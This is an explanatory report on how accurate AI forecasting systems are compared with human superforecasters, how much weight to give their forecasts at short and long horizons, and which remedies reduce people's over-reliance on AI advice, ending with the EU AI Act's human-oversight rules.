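| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The improvement between spring 2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be chance, though the questions were different. The small change since then could easily be chance, and so could the professionals' remaining lead in the summer (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to 6, so the bots' equivalent of 70% could be from about 66% to 74%. The two teams were close, but the result doesn't establish which was better.

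The professionals and the bots also forecast differently. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, well above the 50% expected by chance. The bots nearly made up for this because they often won by larger margins. A user who cares most about avoiding a few very bad forecasts might therefore prefer the bots, even though the professionals more often won by a little.

Only carefully selected bots came this close to the professionals. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against them, about the same as the best bots in 2024. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

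A bot's rank also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's in-house bots, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. That put it in the top 3%, but many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, 33rd place was below the middle.

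More elaborate bots did better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### Which claim the results support

On ForecastBench, the best specialised AI systems are about as accurate as the median forecast of superforecasters working largely alone in July 2024. The claim covers yes-or-no questions about public data series and prediction-market topics, with a recent market price available for the market questions. The comparison is indirect, and for the newest systems in the July announcement it is based on outcomes that came within about two months. In Metaculus's more direct comparison, a team of the ten best bots is about as accurate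 as ten professionals who can confer, on questions that resolve within about four months.

Neither result establishes that AI beats the best human teams, or that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how likely a strike would be if the government intervened, and that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November still thought it was behind top superforecasters.

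Forecasters who are equally accurate can also make the same mistakes. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Someone who saw both groups give 5% might have taken their agreement as strong confirmation of the estimate.

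Which system the shipping manager uses matters more than whether it matches superforecasters. Suppose she is about as accurate as the public's median forecast, her errors are independent of the AI's, and 0.08 of everyone's Brier score is unavoidable. The best weight to give the AI's forecast would be about 0.77 for the leading specialised AI but only about 0.45 for an ordinary language model. Both weights should probably be higher, because one person is usually less accurate than the median of many. Alexander puts ordinary models about six months behind the specialised ones, so this difference may not last. But if she reads that AI has matched the superforecasters and gives a weight of 0.77 to a model that should get 0.45, she will rely on it too much.

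## Relying on a short-horizon record for long-horizon questions

AI forecasters earned their 2026 reputation on questions that resolved within weeks or months. Governments and companies often need to know about events years away, for example when deciding whether to build a port. An AI forecaster answers such a question as readily as one about next month. To judge that answer from the forecaster's record, people need to know how its accuracy changes with the horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome.

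### A ministry asks about the next ten years

Suppose a transport ministry has spent a year asking a forecasting system about events in the coming month, such as strikes and closures of shipping routes, and the system has done well. The ministry now wants to know how likely it is that container traffic at the country's main port will double within ten years. It will build a new terminal if the chance is above 50%. Its own analysts put the chance at 40%, and the system puts it at 65%.

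Suppose the analysts' one-month estimates typically miss the true chance by 10 percentage points and the system's by 5. If the errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight for the system is 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8. If the typical errors at ten years are 15 points for the analysts and 20 for the system, the best weight falls to 15² / (15² + 20²), or 0.36. The ministry would build the terminal with a weight of 0.8, which gives a combined estimate of 60%, but not with 0.36, which gives 49%.

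If the ministry keeps the old weight for all its ten-year questions, its mean squared error is

0.2² × 15² + 0.8² × 20² = 265.

The best weight would give 144, and ignoring the system would give 225. The ministry therefore does worse using the weight that worked well for a year than it would by ignoring the system.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured such errors at ten years. The system could just as well remain more accurate than the analysts. The table compares the first case with one in which the two ten-year errors are swapped.

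| Weight on the system | Mean squared error if the analysts miss by 15 and the system by 20 | Mean squared error if the analysts miss by 20 and the system by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 225 | 400 |
| 0.36 | 144 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 156 | 156 |
| 0.64 | 193 | 144 |
| 0.8 | 265 | 160 |
| 1 (copy it) | 400 | 225 |

In the second case, ignoring the system is the worst choice and keeping the weight of 0.8 is nearly the best. If both one-month errors had doubled, to 20 for the analysts and 10 for the system, 0.8 would still be the best weight. Keeping 0.8 is worse than ignoring the system only if the system's typical error is more than about 1.2 times the analysts'.

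Either result is plausible. Part of an AI system's advantage on short-horizon questions presumably comes from quickly reading the latest news, data and market prices, which matter less for an outcome ten years away. But people also make mistakes about long periods that a computer can avoid. For example, an event with a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years, and people often don't raise their estimates that far.

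### Errors that arrive too late

The system's 65% looks the same whether the question is about next month or the next decade, so the figure gives the ministry no reason to weight it differently. People in the advice experiments tended to give advice about the same weight on every question, and when difficulty mattered, they relied on advice more for harder questions. The ministry might therefore give the system more weight at ten years than at one month.

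In some experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The ministry won't see any mistakes in its ten-year forecasts for a decade. If it asks ten one-month questions and ten ten-year questions every month, it will have about 1,200 outcomes for the short questions before it has any for the long ones. Throughout that decade, it will keep taking reassurance from the short-horizon record. When the first ten-year forecasts come due, the results will be evidence about a system that the ministry probably replaced years earlier.

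*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a similar problem with forecasts of human extinction and other global catastrophes, which have "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A proxy is an earlier sign of how a forecast is doing. The ministry does have one in annual traffic growth, which must average about 7% for traffic to double in ten years. But two years of slow growth would be only modest evidence about the other eight.

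Some long-range questions may never get a clear answer. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave 7%. One of its reasons was that the country doesn't routinely measure how often people catch colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate.

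Older forecasts have the same weakness. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to score, and that others depended on figures that nobody was reliably collecting by the time the forecasts came due. The results of a study of long-range forecasts that the foundation commissioned were also hard to learn from.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

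The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

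Some participants specialised in nuclear proliferation or in border disputes, and the others were well-educated generalists. The table shows their Brier scores and, for comparison, the score of someone who knew in advance what share of the events would happen and gave that share as the probability of every event.

| Question and horizon | Share that happened | Stating that share every time | Specialists | Generalists |
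|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse at longer horizons, but part of that is unavoidable, because an event with a 23% chance is harder to predict than one with a 2% chance. Comparing them with the third column is more informative. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third lower than that of the constant forecast at 5 years, but only about 12% lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still half that of the constant forecast at 25 years.

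Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how often the forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. The nuclear specialists did so 98% of the time at 5 years and 97% at 25, while the generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

Forecast accuracy therefore changed very differently over time for the two subjects. The commentator Daniel Treisman attributed this to how regular the causes are. A country needs a few identifiable things to build a bomb, including the technology and a government that wants one, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Treisman also noted that long-range forecasts can be easier than short-range ones, citing the effect of economic development on democracy. If that is right, the ministry should ask what drives traffic at its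 port before assuming that traffic is harder to forecast ten years ahead than one month ahead.

The nuclear result gives some support for using a short-horizon record to judge long-horizon forecasts, since the specialists were ahead of the generalists at both 5 and 25 years. But it depends on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. At 25 years, the specialists gave these changes a 71% to 75% chance, while the generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Tetlock and colleagues tested the specialists' lead on 126 combinations of country and horizon, but these overlap heavily, so the lead is less certain than it would be with 126 independent cases.

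Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of success, and the period was relatively calm. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The shortest horizon was five years, sixty times the ministry's one-month horizon, so the study can't show whether skill over weeks carries over to years.

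The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthened. Most of those who gave an event at least a 10% chance within 5 years gave it a lower chance within 10 or 25 years than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic.

The same study shows that even 25 years of feedback can settle little. In 1997, the specialists gave an average 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. No country used one, so the specialists scored better. If the true risk had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no such attack in 25 years. If one had occurred in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists, averaging 0.85 against 0.73.

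### Tests that are still running

The more recent Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may eventually provide more evidence about extrapolating from short to long horizons. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts in the tournament, some of them about the distant future. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that one aim was to learn whether accuracy on short-term questions is related to people's long-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these.

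Such a comparison can show whether people who are good at short-term questions have different views about the long term, but not whether those views are right. If accurate forecasters all gave a low risk of catastrophe by 2100, they might be drawing on skill or on an assumption that worked in calm years.

Tests of AI systems are even less advanced. Neither the *FutureEval spring results* nor ForecastBench yet has outcomes for forecasts made three or more years ahead. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers sort the forecasts of three specialised AI systems by horizon. Since the forecasts date from July, only the short-horizon ones can have been fully scored by now.

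### What would happen if

The ministry wants to know how much building the terminal would change the chance that traffic doubles. Philip Tetlock's group accepts a similar criticism from another commentator, Paul Poast. In their example, a forecast gives a 30% chance that Iran will openly become a nuclear power, but policymakers would find it much more useful to know how far sanctions or threats would change that figure.

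AI systems did poorly in the Forecasting Research Institute's test of conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to afterwards, in November 2026, expected gradual improvement and were working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months. Three forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts, although no one has established how good they are.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a trade boom has a 50% chance of happening. In a boom, there is an 80% chance that the ministry builds a new terminal and a 60% chance that traffic doubles, whether or not it builds. Without a boom, those chances are 20% and 10%. Traffic then doubles in 50% of the cases in which the ministry builds and in 20% of those in which it doesn't. A forecaster who reports 50% and 20% is correct, but the terminal has no effect on traffic, and the difference arises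 only because the ministry tends to build during booms.

Asking about each situation separately removes the illusion. The chance is 60% in a boom and 10% otherwise, with or without the terminal. Alexander's experts suggested building causal forecasts this way, from many conditional ones. Ten background factors with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through but feasible for an AI. The method still fails if nobody thinks to include an important factor, such as the boom.

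Checking the result is harder still, because if the ministry doesn't build, nobody will learn what would have happened if it had. Researchers at the institute are therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This shows them the whole range of outcomes, including the effect of the change. Alexander's guess, which is a useful starting point, is that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in the world.

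### A 5% chance that came true

Alexander treats AI as an exception to forecasters' good record. He cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of the math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether they always work (Chivers, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November, a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize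 problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, two organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library endorsed the proof (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

Alexander gives the 5% without the wording of the question, which matters a great deal on this subject. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who had answered a similar question for the institute's panel on AI, about whether AI would solve a Millennium Problem or substantially help to solve one. Mayland gave a 2% chance of this by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both the panel's experts and its superforecasters.

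Mayland gave 2% because the panel's question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepted the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The institute therefore can't accept either of the 2026 solutions before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% will almost certainly get an excellent score. But it would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance of AI finding a solution by 2027. The 5% presumably referred to finding a solution, since the rules made acceptance by the end of 2026 practically impossible.

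Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter in another respect, since it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030. None of these forecasts covers the same period as the 5% estimate, so they can't confirm it.

### What one miss can show

Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but it is evidence. Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance that these forecasters were far too cautious about AI, so that events they put at 5% really happened 40% of the time. The solution was eight times as likely if that was true as if the 5% was right, so the reader should raise the 10% to 47%.

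A failed forecast is weaker evidence against the forecaster if the reader heard of it only because it failed. If twenty independent events are each given a perfectly calibrated 5% forecast, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens, and a critic can then cite that forecast alone.

A wider set of forecasts is more persuasive. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with what happened. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was bolder than most forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July.

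Long-range forecasts did no better. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. AI did so in 2026, about 28 years earlier, despite the researchers' expertise. Their median allowed for earlier dates, so it doesn't mean they ruled out 2026.

Nearly all of these errors were in the same direction, which would be very unlikely if they were independent. They probably weren't, since one unexpected acceleration in AI would make every such forecast too low. However, Todd thinks most forecasters were right to expect that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

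The 5% forecast had a horizon of only about six months, so it gives almost no direct evidence about accuracy at ten years. It is better evidence that skill on one subject may not carry over to another, even over a short period. The ministry would be changing both the subject and the time horizon if it moved from questions about strikes next month to questions about trade over the next decade. Its trade question also depends partly on AI, because automation could change what factories make and where. Forecasters who underestimate AI could therefore be wrong about the port as well.

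### Why the ministry might defer anyway

There is little evidence for trusting either AI systems or the ministry's analysts on ten-year forecasts. The best study of human forecasts over decades had 47 participants and included only three cases of a country becoming a nuclear power. How much weight the ministry should give the system depends on how the system's errors compare with the analysts'. Uncertainty about the system's accuracy is therefore a reason to give it less weight only if the ministry knows more about its analysts' accuracy, and most ministries have never scored their analysts' forecasts at any horizon.

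Tetlock and colleagues describe a second argument, that people would have to be certain that whatever made a forecaster's record good has stopped working before they could give that record no weight at all. Sceptics reply that false reassurance about an unknowable future can be worse than admitting ignorance. This is a good reason not to copy the system's 65%, but a much weaker reason to ignore it entirely.

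FutureSearch's forecast about colds took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars, so most people who ask an AI would otherwise have relied on their own guess. A competing AI system, Preseen, put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could have made the same mistake from the same public information. Nobody will know the outcome before 2040, and one outcome won't distinguish FutureSearch's 7% from Preseen's 8.8%.

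Alexander did not always defer to AI forecasts. He asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. Alexander, who supports the campaign for such a treaty, remained hopeful because he thought the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved accurate. He admits that it looks bad to reject their forecasts the first time they challenge his views.

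His reason is sound, but it applies equally to the question about colds, where the answer wasn't unwelcome. If people remember the limits of a track record only when they dislike a forecast, they will never use a forecast to correct their own views. The ministry could avoid this by deciding how much weight to give the system on ten-year questions before seeing its answer.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander also doubts that good forecasts will change much, because governments already adopt policies that no informed expert supports. He does expect people to accept a precise figure such as 11% from an AI, even though they would call it fake if it came from a human expert. If he is right about governments, the greater danger is that the ministry will ignore the system.

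The ministry's figures support some deference to the system. When the system is the less accurate of the two, the mean squared error is 265 with a weight of 0.8 and 225 if the system is ignored. When it is the more accurate, the error is 160 with a weight of 0.8 and 400 if it is ignored. If the two cases are equally likely, a weight of 0.8 is excessive but still better on average than no weight. A plain average of the two estimates is better than either, with an error of 156 in both cases.

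## What reduces over-reliance, and when checking makes results worse

The transport ministry could decide how much weight to give the forecasting system before seeing its answer. Researchers have instead mostly tested remedies meant to change how a person treats each answer. They often judge these remedies by how seldom people accept wrong advice. A remedy can do well on that measure because people accept less advice, right or wrong, even if their final answers are no better.

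### Making people answer for the result

Making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the cockpit study. Mosier and colleagues found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more, but conscientious pilots may feel accountable and check often regardless of what they are told.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also reports a benefit. In that study, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

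In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing accountability by reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help. Participants chose suitable candidates more often when they learned about the AI's error rates and biases, or when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. Accountability may give people a reason to check but help only when they have something to check against, such as a gauge.

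Forecasts are harder to check, and accountability could backfire. If the shipping manager's boss judges her by whether the dockers strike, she may decide it is safest to copy the model's 73%, because she can blame the model if things go wrong. Her boss could avoid this by judging her on many forecasts, or on whether she looked up last week's union vote.

### An estimate of one's own first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

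| Correctly identified the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the other three designs. Researchers would usually count that as a reduction in over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions.

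Overall accuracy barely changed, because a loss on the questions the AI got right nearly cancelled the gain on those it got wrong. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that the three designs lowered accuracy on these from about 72% to 67%. Both groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, which would have given them 75% accuracy overall.

People rated the three designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that buys the tool its staff rate highest may get the one they check least.

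Buçinca and colleagues also worried that the remedy mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, those people's share of fully correct answers, which required both the right ingredient and the right replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, so whether the benefit is unequal depends on the measure. The experiment also couldn't separate the effects of answering first, waiting and clicking.

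For a forecast, answering first also keeps the person's estimate a separate source of information. If the shipping manager writes down her 40% before she sees the model's 73%, the model can't influence how she reads the news. However, people may then cling to their first answer. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues note in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that this order can produce under-reliance. In the judge-advisor experiments, which use this order, people move on average only 39% of the way towards the advice.

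Mikhaylova and colleagues propose letting software do the combining. The user states how likely an event seems, the AI gives a yes-or-no prediction, and the software calculates

new probability = (hit rate × prior) / (hit rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior)),

where the prior is the user's first estimate. Suppose a system predicts a strike in 80% of the months that have one and in 20% of those that don't. If it predicts one, a manager who started at 10% should move to 31%, and one who started at 50% should move to 80%.

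They had not tested the idea, and it has two weaknesses. If the manager's prior and the AI's prediction use the same evidence, the formula counts that evidence twice, as the radiologists did. The formula also needs a yes-or-no prediction. A stated 73% normally already includes the base rate of strikes, so the software would have to remove that rate before combining the estimate with her prior.

### Showing confidence and giving reasons

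Displaying a machine's confidence in its predictions can also help people decide when to doubt them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had people predict whether someone's income was above $50,000, with advice from an AI. Showing the AI's confidence changed when people followed its advice but did not make their answers more accurate.

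Recognising that a machine's answer is doubtful helps only if the person has a better one, and people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments usually didn't. The radiologists were also no more accurate on average with an AI's probabilities than without them.

Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which the mere presence of an explanation led people to trust the AI more and accept more of its mistakes, even though designers add explanations to help people spot faulty reasoning. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tested explanations, but with only nine new participants, so their result is weak evidence.

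In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and finally its explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but they were more confident. They had read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so copying its answers would have made them much more accurate if it did as well on these questions. Judging from the published statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect of explanations on accuracy.

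Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people were slightly more confident with an AI's answer than without one, and adding an explanation made no detectable difference. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations from language models did raise confidence.

There is little evidence on what reduces over-reliance on language models. In Recchia and colleagues' study, showing people arguments for both possible answers did not reliably improve accuracy. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher's commentary in Tech Policy Press, reports that people relied more over time on AI systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing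 even obvious errors. If that holds for forecasts, a chatbot that first asks the manager what she knows about the dispute might be safer than one that starts with an estimate of 73%.

### Ranges, round numbers and confidence levels

US intelligence agencies separate how likely an event is from how well supported the judgement is. Their standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns percentage ranges to likelihood words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood. An analyst might write that a strike is likely, then add in the next sentence that confidence is low because the union has not published its vote.

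Confidence in an estimate determines how far the reader should move toward it. Suppose the manager's 40% typically misses the true chance by 10 percentage points, and that her errors and the model's are independent and unbiased. If the model's 73% typically misses by 5 points, its best weight is 0.8 and she should end at about 66%. If it typically misses by 20 points, its best weight is 0.2 and she should end at about 47%. She can't tell which case applies if she sees only the 73%.

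The likelihood words discard information, however, because 56% and 79% are both "likely", and such coarse categories made forecasts less accurate in Friedman and colleagues' data. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would lose much less information, adding only about 0.0002 to the average Brier score even if every digit were informative. A rounded percentage with a separate statement of confidence would therefore keep nearly all the useful information and look less exact.

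A range such as 60% to 85% could serve the same purpose, but only if readers know what it covers. It might show how much the model's answer varies between runs, how much different models disagree, or how far the estimate could move when new evidence arrives. The range between runs would usually be much narrower than the other two, and a reader who took it for the full uncertainty would trust the model too much.

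Gaertig and Simmons tested ranges only with human advisers. The closest test with model forecasts is Westwood and colleagues' imaginary election, in which a margin of error made no difference to people's answers. None of the experiments described here tested whether rounded percentages or separate confidence levels help people give a machine's estimate the right weight, so both remain proposals.

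### When correction makes the answer worse

People who check an AI's answers more carefully may make them worse if they are less accurate than the AI. Suppose a person reviewing yes-or-no answers catches 60% of an AI's errors but also overturns 10% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 30 cases out of 100, the reviewer fixes 18 and spoils 7, which raises accuracy from 70% to 81%. If the AI is wrong in only 10 cases, the reviewer fixes 6 and spoils 9, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 87%. This reviewer lowers accuracy whenever the AI is wrong less than one time in seven.

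A similar limit applies to probabilities. Let r be the person's error variance divided by the machine's, and suppose that the errors are unbiased and independent. A person who gives the machine weight w does better than the machine alone only if

w > (r − 1) / (r + 1).

If people give the machine's estimate a weight of 0.39, the average in the advice experiments, their corrections make it less accurate once r is above about 2.3. If the person's typical error is three times the machine's, r is 9 and any weight below 0.8 makes the result worse. The best weight is then 0.9, so the person can still improve the machine's estimate, but only by changing it very little.

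*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best overview of how well people and AI perform together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

| Comparison | Average difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
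| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

In a set of experiments with the same design, an AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to leave the reviews to the AI. People classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust a machine's answer.

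Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, but results varied enormously between experiments, so either could still have an effect in a particular setting. The comparison with the better of the person and the AI is also somewhat harsh. When the two are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher, so the higher score tends to overstate that one's ability. And someone choosing a system in advance may not know which is better.

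Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 papers and offered a more hopeful explanation. Only ten of the papers had a condition that gave participants the right answers as they went along, and participants typically worked through just 30 cases. Most therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

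Results with explanations but no feedback averaged 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person or the machine alone. With both explanations and feedback, they averaged 0.30 above it, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and only 24 results were available. None of the experiments varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Berger and colleagues also warn that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder, which is a problem for both the manager, whose feedback is noisy, and the ministry, whose feedback will come ten years late.

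Human judgement can be used without giving a person the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used more than 2,100 case descriptions and five AI models. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results. The manager's firm could likewise collect her forecast and the model's separately and average them by a fixed rule. By the formula above, a plain average beats the model alone only if r is below 3, which may be why averaging failed in the venture-forecasting tournament.

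She should still override the model when she has important information that it lacks, such as a settlement announced that morning. A firm could allow departures from the combined forecast only when someone names a fact missing from the model's inputs. This would prevent many harmful corrections based on a vague feeling that 73% is too high. The rule is a proposal, but it has some support from Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's experiment, in which people did better once they knew which factors the algorithm used.

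### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of some AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, particularly when the system informs human decisions.

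Teaching people about these errors helps only modestly. In Skitka's second simulator experiment, students who had learned about them still followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as the other students. Article 14 sets no numerical test of whether overseers catch errors or improve accuracy. But it also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a right to have a person reconsider a decision may be worth some loss of average accuracy.

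The article applies only to high-risk systems, which are either AI systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III or AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and the courts. A court's tool for scoring defendants would normally fall under Annex III, and an AI that reads X-rays would normally fall under the rules for regulated products. The Act separately excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, an exclusion that could cover some forecasting bots (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

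A general forecasting tool is usually not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list forecasts of strikes, port traffic or world events. The intended use matters more than the technology. If the shipping firm used a model to predict which employees would perform badly, and promoted or dismissed people accordingly, the employment rules would apply. A firm that turned a general chatbot into such a tool could take on the provider's duties.

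As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI just before most of them were due to take effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

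*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the postponement left the oversight duties for Annex III systems unchanged. The rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. Under those rules, the manager may learn that her 73% came from a machine, but the provider doesn't have to tell her how often the machine's 73% forecasts come true.
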